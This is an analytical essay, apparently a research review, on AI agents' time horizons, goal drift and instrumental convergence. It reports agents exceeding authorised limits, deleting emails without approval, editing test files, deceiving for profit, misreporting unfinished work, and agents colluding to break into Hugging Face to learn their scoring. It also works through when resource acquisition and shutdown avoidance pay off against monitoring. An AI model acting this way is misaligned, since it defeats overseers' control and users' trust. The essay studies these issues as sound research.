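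Newer Claude Opus models have twice earned less than older ones on Vending-Bench. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), about $1,900 less than Opus 5. That difference could be chance, since the margin of error for Opus 5 alone is about $2,100. Opus 4.8 also earned less than an older model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier Claude models had deceived others to earn more, while Opus 4.8 showed no sign of this. If honesty reduces earnings in the simulation, a model can earn less while being just as coherent.

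Over a longer period, time horizons and performance on long runs have improved together. In early 2025 the best horizons were around an hour, and every model tested in *Vending-Bench* failed to keep working coherently in some runs. The leading models of 2026 have horizons of many hours and work steadily through the whole simulated year. Part of the improvement on long runs may come from the better tools for notes and reminders in the benchmark's second version.

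So a large increase in the horizon probably goes with longer coherent runs, but the horizon is a poor guide to which of two current models will do better over a year of business. A fairer comparison would record the day each run stopped doing useful work instead of the bank balance. Andon Labs could also run some older models with the new tools, to separate the effect of the tools from that of the models.

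### Notes, files and teams

Eleven days of work on Bun would not fit in any model's context window, and neither would a month of Project Vend. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, explains why this needn't stop a project. It distinguishes between how many steps a task requires, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether a system keeps information for later. A model with a short context window can work through a long task if the software around it saves what the next steps will need and discards the rest.

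Suppose the agent running the vending machine orders drinks on a Tuesday and writes itself a note that they should arrive on Friday. By Friday, the order may have dropped out of its context. A reminder brings back the note, and the agent checks the storage room and complains to the supplier if the drinks aren't there. The agent as a whole has remembered the order, even though the model itself has not. This works only if the model wrote down the right thing on Tuesday, before it knew what would matter. If it had mistakenly noted that the drinks had already arrived, it would have carried forward the kind of false belief that wrecked the early runs.

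A team of agents divides the work further. An agent fixing one compiler error in Bun needed the error, the nearby code and the two guide files. It did not need to know why Sumner preferred Rust or what the other 63 agents were doing. The saved code, the list of errors and the test results recorded the state of the project, so a new agent could take over from there.

The surrounding software can also hide that a team of agents has stopped working. Wang and colleagues examined records of 58 failed runs by a team in which one agent coordinated the others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinator, and the software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. From outside, such a run looks as if the agents had worked to the end and got the answer wrong.

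Chen and colleagues conclude that the surrounding software often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does, and that the same model completes longer tasks in better software. They consider it an open problem how much each contributes. This question matters less for a working definition of sustained goal pursuit, because the definition applies to agents, and an agent includes its scaffold, along with any notes and files. People also use diaries and to-do lists, and we don't say that someone has stopped pursuing a goal because she looked up the next step.

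It matters more which part of the work the agents did themselves. Vending-Bench 2 and the Bun project differ on most parts of the definition.

| Part of sustained goal pursuit | Vending-Bench 2 | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course | The agent, over thousands of messages | Software that kept assigning work until none was left |
| Keeping the same goal | The agent, with fixed instructions and its own notes | Sumner, with the guide files |
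| Choosing subgoals | The agent | Mostly Sumner |
| Judging progress | The agent, mainly from sales and its bank balance | The compiler and the tests, with Sumner checking |
| Recovering from errors | The agent | Agents for faults in the code, Sumner for faults in the process |

By this definition, the vending machine agent comes closer to sustained pursuit than the agents that rewrote Bun, although the Bun agents' work was far more impressive. The Bun project pursued one goal for 11 days, but only if we count Sumner as part of it, because without him the agents might have produced a program that compiled but did very little.

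Using many short-lived agents doesn't by itself rule out sustained pursuit. A company can spend ten years building a railway even if no employee stays that long, because managers hand over the plans and check the work against them. A team of agents could do the same if an agent took over the manager's job. It would have to write the guides, divide the work, and notice when the others were following an instruction in a way that defeated its purpose. The chief executive at the newspaper's kiosk was an early and poor attempt at something like this. A more informative test would be to repeat a project like Bun with an agent in Sumner's place and count how many of the false starts it caught.

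## Do agents keep the same goal over a long run?

An agent that fails a long task may have kept its goal but fallen short, dropped the goal, or switched to another. The agent that spent 81 turns waiting for an answer from "Alex Turner" had in effect dropped its goal. Some of the agents translating Bun switched goals for a few hours, trying to get the code to compile whether or not it did anything. Both would count as failures in a success rate, as would any attempt where the agent kept its goal but the task was too hard.

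Some benchmarks now partly separate these outcomes. *BizAgentBench* (2026) checks whether an agent doing business tasks reached the goal, followed the required process and respected a set of protections. Claude Opus 5 passed all three checks in 64 percent of runs and broke a process or protection rule in 4 percent. In the other 32 percent, it followed the rules but missed the goal. These figures don't show whether it kept trying during the run.

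### Staying on the task

In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents plan, build and playtest browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls. The context window fills up several times, and each time the software replaces the older history with something shorter (compaction). The researchers measured what share of each agent's work still served the game it had been asked to build. The share was between 96 and 100 percent over full runs and at least 94 percent on the largest tasks. GPT-6 Astra stayed at 100 percent throughout. Kimi K3's share dipped on the largest tasks, but this happened in the first quarter of the run, whereas gradual drift would cause a dip later.

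The agents departed from their plans. On large tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its original plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent in the last quarter of the run. Nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal, and most of it was on features approved after the agent wrote the plan. A test that compared late work with the original plan would have wrongly counted this as drift.

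These results are the best evidence that current models can keep a goal for hours. But nothing in the test encouraged the agents to pursue another goal, and they could always look at the half-built game to recall what they were making.

### What compaction loses

Agents are worse at keeping the limits that came with a goal than the goal itself. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users had set in 44 real sessions before the session history was compacted into a summary. The summaries kept about 81 percent of them. They lost 6.2 percent of the constraints describing what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but it can't learn from them that it should ask before deleting something.

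*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested whether an agent still follows a user's rule after its context is compacted into a summary. The agent was cleaning up an inbox for a user who wanted to approve deletions first. It deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the user's rule. Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number to 13, so losing the rule explains much of the problem but not all.

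The agent's goal had changed from "clean my inbox and ask before deleting" to "clean my inbox", a difference the user would care about. A simple check would miss the change because the agent was still cleaning the inbox.

Compaction can also make an agent lose a subgoal that it chose for itself. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, had to fix the way text copied from a program. The agent worked out how to intercept the program's copy function and decided to do that. After its history was compacted, it built a workaround instead and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

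The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. With its full history, the agent carried out its original decision in all 15 runs. After a standard summary, it did so in 13 of 35. The researchers' own method, which keeps word for word everything the agent wrote outside its private reasoning, raised this to 24 of 35. When GPT-6.1 Terra took over from the same point, it kept to the decision in none of 20 runs after its own standard summary, and in 14 of 20 with a version of the researchers' method.

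Most of the Qwen runs that changed course did so because the agent had come to believe that the approach couldn't work, a doubt it had already raised and resolved before the compaction. Terra's summaries all described the unfinished work as a completed investigation that had found no way in. The agents were still trying to fix the copied text, but they had lost a decision and the reasons for it. The researchers chose this single case because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the failure rates are weak evidence about typical sessions.

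### Resisting a competing goal

A harder test gives the agent reasons to change its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of investments at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The instructions set one goal, either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Every stock serves one goal or the other. In each simulated quarter, the agent buys and sells stocks and receives news articles and emails that contain arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch to it.

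Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift in each quarter as

D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B

where A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and B is the total budget. An agent with 80 percent of its budget in the right stocks and 20 percent in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and it can return to 0 if the agent corrects itself.

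Over 30 quarters, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal. Every newer model, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no drift or almost none. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Reasoning models did better, though some recognised the right goal and still didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a simpler simulation, where agents had to order an emergency-room queue, almost all the models recovered after the same kind of takeover.

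In another version, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal first and then return to its main one. Most models drifted more when the temporary phase lasted 32 quarters instead of 16. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, they typically put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. It looks more like failing at a goal than replacing it, since the agents were spending new money on the right goal.

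The score can also be high because an agent is too persistent. When the researchers reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one.

### Does a longer context cause drift?

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. Their main drift score is the share of the budget that an agent puts into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it puts there under pressure. An agent that falls from 80 to 60 percent has a drift of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When the goal was to minimise emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling agents that this was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated drift when they faced only pressure.

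Even with that wording, most of the models drifted when they had to return to their original goal after a temporary one, and they drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. At the end of most of its runs in the hardest setting, it also named a goal matching the competing one, which suggests it had replaced its original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did this, and stayed almost entirely on its assigned goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

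To test whether length was responsible, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in almost every case. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of replaced responses. Agents therefore seem to drift more by copying the behaviour in their history, as Sinha and colleagues' models did with their own arithmetic errors, than by forgetting a distant instruction. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

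Some drift occurs because the assigned goal conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing instruction and 12 requests in a row. In one test, the instruction was to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code favoured keeping it. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth request. The model drifted little when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

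GPT-5 mini was also one of the two steadiest models in the trading simulation, so how well a model keeps a goal depends partly on the goal. GPT-5 mini had not lost track of the instruction, since a second check found it explicitly planning the violations. A human programmer might also eventually refuse to skip the security check.

### Does the agent use all of its ability?

An agent can also keep its goal and put too little work into it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities and resources it has towards a given goal. They calculate it as

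G = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the predicted result if the model used its abilities fully.

In one task, the model builds the tallest tower it can by choosing two blocks from a set of up to five. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. The model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of around 10 percent. To estimate R*, the researchers first ask the model only to find the height of one block. They then simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully.

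Suppose this predicts that one model's towers will average 17 cm, but they average 16 cm. The model's score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A second model is worse at measuring, so its predicted average is only 16 cm. Its towers also average 16 cm, so its score is 1. The two models do equally well, but only the second does as well as it can.

Every model tested took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. The larger task's extra length did not explain the drop. GPT-4o could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than models that were worse at building when it also had to choose the arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Models ranked in roughly the same order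 across the four main tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable.

The measure assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks, but a model may have other aims, such as keeping its answers short. The models are from early 2025 or earlier. Reasoning models were hard to test because they often invented the results of their own actions.

Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, made a similar comparison with newer models over much longer sessions. They gave agents up to 40 tasks in a row without clearing the history, then compared the results with those from the same tasks in fresh sessions. All three models wrote 20 to 60 percent less per task in the long sessions. On one benchmark, the drop began with the second task, well before the context window filled.

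Less effort is a sign of weaker goal pursuit only when a model's results fall below what it can achieve. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the drop in effort was mostly efficiency. They reused what they had learned about the code, and their average success rates stayed within two percentage points of those in fresh sessions. GPT-5.4 did become less consistent, and the share of coding tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. DeepSeek v4 Pro's average success rate fell by 5.9 points, and on the coding tasks it made 542 edits to existing test files, compared with 56 in fresh sessions.

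### Do varied errors show a weak goal?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They run a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from run to run. Suppose an agent should keep 100 cans in stock. If it ends every run with 90, its bias is 10 and its variance is zero. If half its runs end with 90 and half with 110, its bias is zero and its variance is 100. The squared error is 100 in both cases. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

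The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and other tasks. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. This held even among repeated attempts at the same question, where the longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half but less consistent. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, in some tests, less consistent on hard ones. The researchers conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably vary and not reflect any stable goal.

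The measurements support the finding about length better than the conclusion about goals. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that the measure of incoherence is a share of the model's error, so a model that almost never fails can still score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent.

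The problem is clearest for a single test that an agent either passes or fails. If the agent passes with probability p, its mean squared error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is p. An agent that passes 90 percent of the time is therefore rated more incoherent (0.9) than one that never passes (0).

On about two-thirds of METR tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either passed every run or failed every run. If it had an even chance of passing each run of the remaining third, the same calculation attributes only about 17 percent of its error to variance and the rest to bias. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 consistently pursued the wrong goal, because it may have been unable to do the tasks it always failed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise warns against taking consistent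 failure to mean that an agent has no goal.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that longer attempts vary more. A question that needs only a short argument may have just one or two plausible answers, while one that needs a long argument can have many. Longer attempts would then vary more with any model, because of the questions.

The measure also compares separate runs, but an agent keeps or loses a goal within a single run. Ten agents told to make money might open ten different shops and lose different amounts, even if each pursued profit from start to finish. One of the researchers replied to RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had studied only how consistent errors are across samples.

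Some unwanted behaviour is also very consistent. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stay within the limits of a task, such as which data and tools they may use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded those limits in 57 percent of runs. Three models did so in more than half of their runs, and when one of them committed a violation on a task, it committed one in about 83 to 86 percent of repeated runs of that task. Averaging several attempts would do little to correct such errors.

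### Do models with longer horizons keep their goals better?

Across model generations, time horizons have lengthened and goals have become steadier. GPT-4o mini drifted easily, while most leading models of late 2025 resisted the same pressure. GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of about forty hours, kept to its task through game builds lasting hours. Newer models also stayed on course better in the business simulations.

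The ranking is much less clear among models of a similar age. GPT-5 mini recovered from another agent's drift more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model. After a standard summary, a small open model sometimes kept the approach it had chosen, while GPT-6.1 Terra lost that approach in every run.

Success on a long METR task shows that the agent kept the goal well enough to finish. But nobody in METR's tasks argues for a different goal, and the scoring program may not detect that an agent has broken an instruction about how to work. A model's time horizon could therefore double without any change in how well it resists pressure to change its goal or retains limits on how it should work.

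None of these experiments measured both a model's time horizon and its goal drift, and none tracked an agent's goal over days of real running time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) states that testers have no accepted criterion for goal drift, and that distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation is still an open problem.

Researchers could measure both by having a colleague with no authority over the task message the agent halfway through a week-long run, arguing for a related but different goal. Comparing these runs with undisturbed ones would show how often the message changed the outcome, and the agent's later actions would show whether it had failed at the goal, dropped it or replaced it. In some runs the user should legitimately change the goal, because otherwise an agent that ignored every message would score perfectly. Whether an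 agent keeps its goal affects whether it would have lasting reasons to gather resources or avoid interruption.

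## Does a longer measured horizon change instrumental reasoning?

An agent can gather resources or resist interruption only because doing so helps it reach some other goal. Whether this is worth the effort depends partly on how much work the agent has left. A rising time horizon would therefore matter a great deal if it meant agents were pursuing goals for longer.

### When a resource pays for itself

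Suppose an agent has T days left to work towards its goal. It can spend c of those days getting a resource, such as a faster computer, that speeds up all its later work by a fraction g. Without the resource, it does T days' worth of work. With it, the agent does (T − c)(1 + g) days' worth, which is more only if

T > c(1 + g) / g

| Time to get the resource | Speed-up | Working time the agent must have left |
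|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | more than 15 minutes |
| 2 hours | 10% | more than 22 hours |
| 2 days | 50% | more than 6 days |
| 2 days | 10% | more than 22 days |
| 2 days | 1% | more than 202 days |

T is how long the agent itself will pursue the goal, whereas a horizon figure measures how long a task takes a person. If an agent with a forty-hour horizon works eight times as fast as a person, it finishes a forty-hour task in five hours. That is too short to justify spending even two hours on a 10 percent speed-up. The same agent would need a task that takes a person about 4,200 hours, or two working years, to have 22 days of nonstop work ahead of it.

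A more skilled agent may also get the resource more quickly. The formula depends only on the ratio of T to c, so an agent that becomes twice as fast at both the task and the acquisition makes the same choice. But if its skill at finding shortcuts improves faster than its skill at the work itself, more shortcuts become worthwhile even though it runs for no longer. Some delays, such as waiting for a person to approve a purchase, hardly shrink with skill.

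The attempt may also be risky. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone notices and ends the run, leaving the agent with no output, the two-day resource with a 10 percent speed-up needs about 46 days to pay off instead of 22. If the risk is above about 9 percent, the resource never pays off, so good monitoring can remove the incentive even for an agent with unlimited time.

Avoiding interruption can be worthwhile with much less time left, because an interruption can stop the agent from doing any of its remaining work. If someone is certain to switch the agent off before it does any useful work, and it can prevent this in five minutes, doing so is worthwhile when it has more than five minutes left. If the chance of being switched off is only 1 percent, the agent needs more than 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours.

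### How far instrumental convergence depends on time

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

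*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument about self-protection to a single case. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try not to be turned off, because it can't play chess when it is off. The argument doesn't require weeks of activity, since a robot with one game left has the same kind of reason to stay on as one with a thousand, though it has less to lose.

The robot does need a goal about what happens in the world, and it needs to know that someone could turn it off. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of long-horizon tasks pointed out that an ordinary chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing to stop a person from flipping the board over. Strong problem-solving doesn't lead a program to prevent such interference if its representation of the problem includes only the board.

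In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future" has a reason to preserve itself, because it can keep working on the goal if it is still around later. He doesn't say how far the goal must extend, and by the calculation above, an hour could be enough.

Bostrom also notes that software agents can copy themselves, so an agent may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. It could instead make sure something else keeps pursuing its goal. T would then be the length of the whole pursuit, which could be much longer than one run.

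Bostrom's argument about resources depends more on cost than on time. He has in mind a superintelligence with no serious rivals and very advanced technology, which could acquire more resources at almost no cost. When c is close to zero, almost any T is long enough. Even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources without limit, if they were free and it had nothing better to do, because it could always use them to check its count again. Bostrom accepts that for agents without such technology, acquiring more resources may often not be worth the cost. For large acquisitions, that is plainly true of today's agents.

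The discussion so far concerns whether an action would be useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that many discussions move too quickly from there to what agents will do. Showing that power would help with many goals doesn't show that agents will seek it, let alone that they will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent might likewise have far more than 22 days left and still leave the resource alone.

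### What the power-seeking theorems assume

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a reward to each state, and an optimal agent moves so as to collect the most reward. The paper defines a state's power as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could expect to collect after leaving that state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

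In Turner and colleagues' main example, the agent can go left, go right or shut down permanently. It can stay for good in one state on the left or in either of two on the right. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will look for the best state to stay in. Shutdown is only one of the four options, so if any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown under most of the resulting reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved that this is true for at least half of them, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to at least three quarters.

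The result depends on the discount factor, γ, which sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90 percent as much, and a reward two steps later for 81 percent. If γ is 0, only the next state counts, so it makes no difference that going right leads to more places than shutting down. Turner and colleagues proved some results for every γ, but these need symmetries in the environment that they describe as hard to satisfy. They proved the broader results, including the one about shutdown, for γ equal to 1. They only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

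The break-even calculation has a similar threshold. Even with unlimited time, an agent benefits from spending two days on a 10 percent speed-up only if its daily discount factor γ is above about 0.953, because 1.1 × γ² must exceed 1.

An unstable goal has the same effect as discounting. If an agent has a 5 percent chance each day of dropping its goal, the expected value of its work on that goal falls by 5 percent each day, and the two-day resource is never worth acquiring. The goal drift and lost instructions seen in long runs therefore weaken the case for slow investments. An agent that foresaw the drift might have a reason to prevent it, as in the drive to protect goals that Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

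A high γ isn't the same as a long running time, because a step in the model could last a second or a week. An agent graded only on the final result of a one-hour run has good reason to give the last minute as much weight as the first, while an agent on a six-month project could in principle care only about the next hour. METR's time horizon doesn't measure γ.

The theorems also assume perfectly optimal agents that can see everything about a simple world, and they weight every shuffled reward function equally. Thorstad questions this equal weighting with a thought experiment. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make agents safe, or a sensible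 agent would see that Dreamland is hardly different from shutdown. In the second case, we can learn little about what the agent will do by counting states.

I find this objection persuasive as a limit on the theorems' predictions.

The proofs are still valid, and they show that an incentive to avoid shutdown can arise without a human-like survival instinct. But developers don't choose reward functions at random, so the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown isn't the probability that a trained model will avoid it.

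### Does finishing long tasks require wanting something?

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an AI's success at long tasks and its tendency to act as if it wants things are more or less the same fact. He uses "wanting" only to describe behaviour, so an agent wants an outcome if it keeps turning back towards it whatever gets in the way. He reasons that long real-world projects go wrong in ways nobody can plan for, so an agent that reliably finishes them must be good at getting past obstacles, and a person who tries to shut it down is then another obstacle. He adds that the agent's target may not be the one its developers trained it on or its user asked for.

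Soares's argument depends on a stable target and a world full of surprises, and length matters mainly because longer projects involve more surprises. So it applies better to running a business for a year than to METR's standard tasks, where the goal is clear and little changes while the agent works. A model could raise its horizon by solving harder problems in a few steps, and Soares's argument gives no reason to expect that this would increase wanting.

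In the Alignment Forum comments on the post, Paul Christiano accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". In Soares's sense, a system wants whatever goal its prompt names if it finds good ways to reach that goal and adapts when something goes wrong. But people can change that goal by changing the prompt, and Christiano says arguments about AI risk need an agent whose goals people can't control or test. He does expect more capable systems to be more likely to want reward, or something closely tied to it, but he thinks this comes from earning high reward in many different situations and has little to do with the length of tasks.

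Defenders of Soares replied that nobody can write out a long plan in advance. A scientist can't decide today how to respond to every possible result of next month's experiment, so something has to keep reasoning as the results come in. Christiano answered that people could just ask the system for the best next action at each step.

Another commenter described how this might work in training. Suppose a company wants an AI to carry out six-month projects. A person reviews its work one hour at a time and rates how well those actions seem to serve the project. The AI might learn to care only about getting a good rating for the current hour, so T would be about an hour even though the project lasted six months. The commenter accepted that such a system might perform worse than one trained on final results, but nobody in the exchange gave evidence of how much worse.

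In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposed that very capable AI could take the form of many services instead of a single agent with its own goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers limited results with limited resources in limited time. Workshop slides from the Future of Humanity Institute (2019) list resources and autonomy as the default goals of agents, and completing the task as the default goal of services.

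The Bun translation is a good example of what Drexler had in mind, because the agents had small jobs while Sumner held the overall goal. No single agent had much reason to prepare for the project's second week, since that agent would no longer be working on it by then.

But a chain of short tasks can belong to one long pursuit. If an AI took over Sumner's role, its T would be the length of the project, and it could have the other agents gather resources. Several people in the LessWrong discussion similarly argued that a system can steer towards a long-term outcome even if none of its parts has that outcome as a goal. Splitting up a project therefore removes the long-term incentive only if nothing with a lasting goal of its own assigns the pieces.

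Pursuing a goal for a long time doesn't have to produce a drive to protect it either. One commenter compared many human goals to a business that sells apple pies while they are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to stay open. A reviewer of Soares's post noted that an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act honestly, and put honesty first whenever the two conflict.

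### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, some AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit known software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score their work, and less to steal the answers.

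The agents chose these steps for instrumental reasons. Breaking in might tell them how the scoring worked, and knowing that might help them get a passing score, though the task itself didn't call for breaking in or learning how it was scored.

The break-even calculation suggests why the agents didn't need weeks ahead of them. Many had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. Further honest work gains such an agent nothing, so anything that might produce a pass is worth trying while there is time left. In the formula, g becomes infinite and T only has to be longer than c.

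Working together lowered the cost as well. If one agent spends c days on something that speeds up the work of n agents, the group gains when

T > c(1 + 1/(ng))

With a hundred agents, a two-day effort that makes everyone 10 percent faster pays off after 2.2 days instead of 22. For an agent that cared only about its own task, it would still take 22 days to pay off. But METR found that some agents were willing to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the group. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this.

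Some agents had budgets that let them run for several days, and about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Persistence may well have made the incident worse. But the activity METR studied lasted less than a week, and hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of learning that it might work. The incident shows that agents can take serious instrumental steps within a limited task, without pursuing a goal for weeks.

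It also weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He suggests that language models understand morality well enough to avoid drastic misreadings of their goals. For example, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. A model's answer to a moral question is therefore poor evidence of what it will do as an agent. This doesn't refute Thorstad's main objection, because breaking into a company to learn about a test is very far from seeking permanent power over humanity.

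There is much less evidence about goals that outlast a task. In the closest case, one agent gave its notes to a newer agent with a much larger budget, which then organised the work of hundreds of other agents. This fits Bostrom's point that a pursuit can continue after the copy that started it is gone. But OpenAI had given both agents the same task, so the handover doesn't show that either had a goal beyond completing it.

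It is harder to explain why some agents took risks for the group if they only wanted to pass their own tasks. They may have cared about the other agents' success, or cooperated out of habit. Some also had little to lose, because the agents recruiting volunteers looked for those that had nearly used up their budgets.

METR did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Most of the leading agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably because of an outside process, so nobody can tell what they would have done after finishing their tasks. METR also had to rely heavily on other AI agents to read the records, and it found their judgment unreliable.

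### What a higher horizon gives grounds to expect

A higher horizon is a good reason to expect more instrumental steps within tasks. An agent that can do harder technical work can usually find more ways to get computing power, information or access, and get them faster. This lowers c, so instrumental steps could become more common even if agents never ran for longer than they do now. In the Hugging Face case, the skills that the test was measuring made the attack possible.

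A longer horizon also gives some reason to expect agents to make investments that take more time, but the effect is gradual. Suppose an agent has a 40-hour horizon and takes five hours to do a task at that horizon. It should spend at most 27 minutes on a 10 percent speed-up. If its horizon rose to 640 hours and it worked no faster, a task at its horizon would take it 80 hours, and it could justify spending just over seven hours on the same speed-up. At the recent pace of four months per doubling, the horizon would take 16 months to rise that far. If agents also became faster at the work, their tasks would take less time, and the limit on how long they should spend on a speed-up would rise more slowly.

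The horizon is very weak evidence of whether an agent has goals that outlast its task. METR's tasks end when the run ends, so an agent gets no credit for acquiring resources to use afterwards or for keeping itself running. A model could reach a one-year horizon on such tasks without ever having a reason to do either. The horizon also doesn't measure how an agent weighs its goal against honesty or limits set by the user, and that weighing determines whether it acts on its instrumental reasons.

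Researchers could test some of this directly by giving an agent a task and an optional tool that takes an hour to set up, then varying how much work they say is left. An agent that reasons about instrumental value should start choosing the tool when it would save about an hour of work. Researchers could then offer a tool that helps only with later tasks, which nobody has asked the agent to prepare for. If the agent gave up part of its score on the current task to get that tool, that would be evidence of an aim that extends beyond the task. Researchers could also check whether models with longer horizons do this more often.
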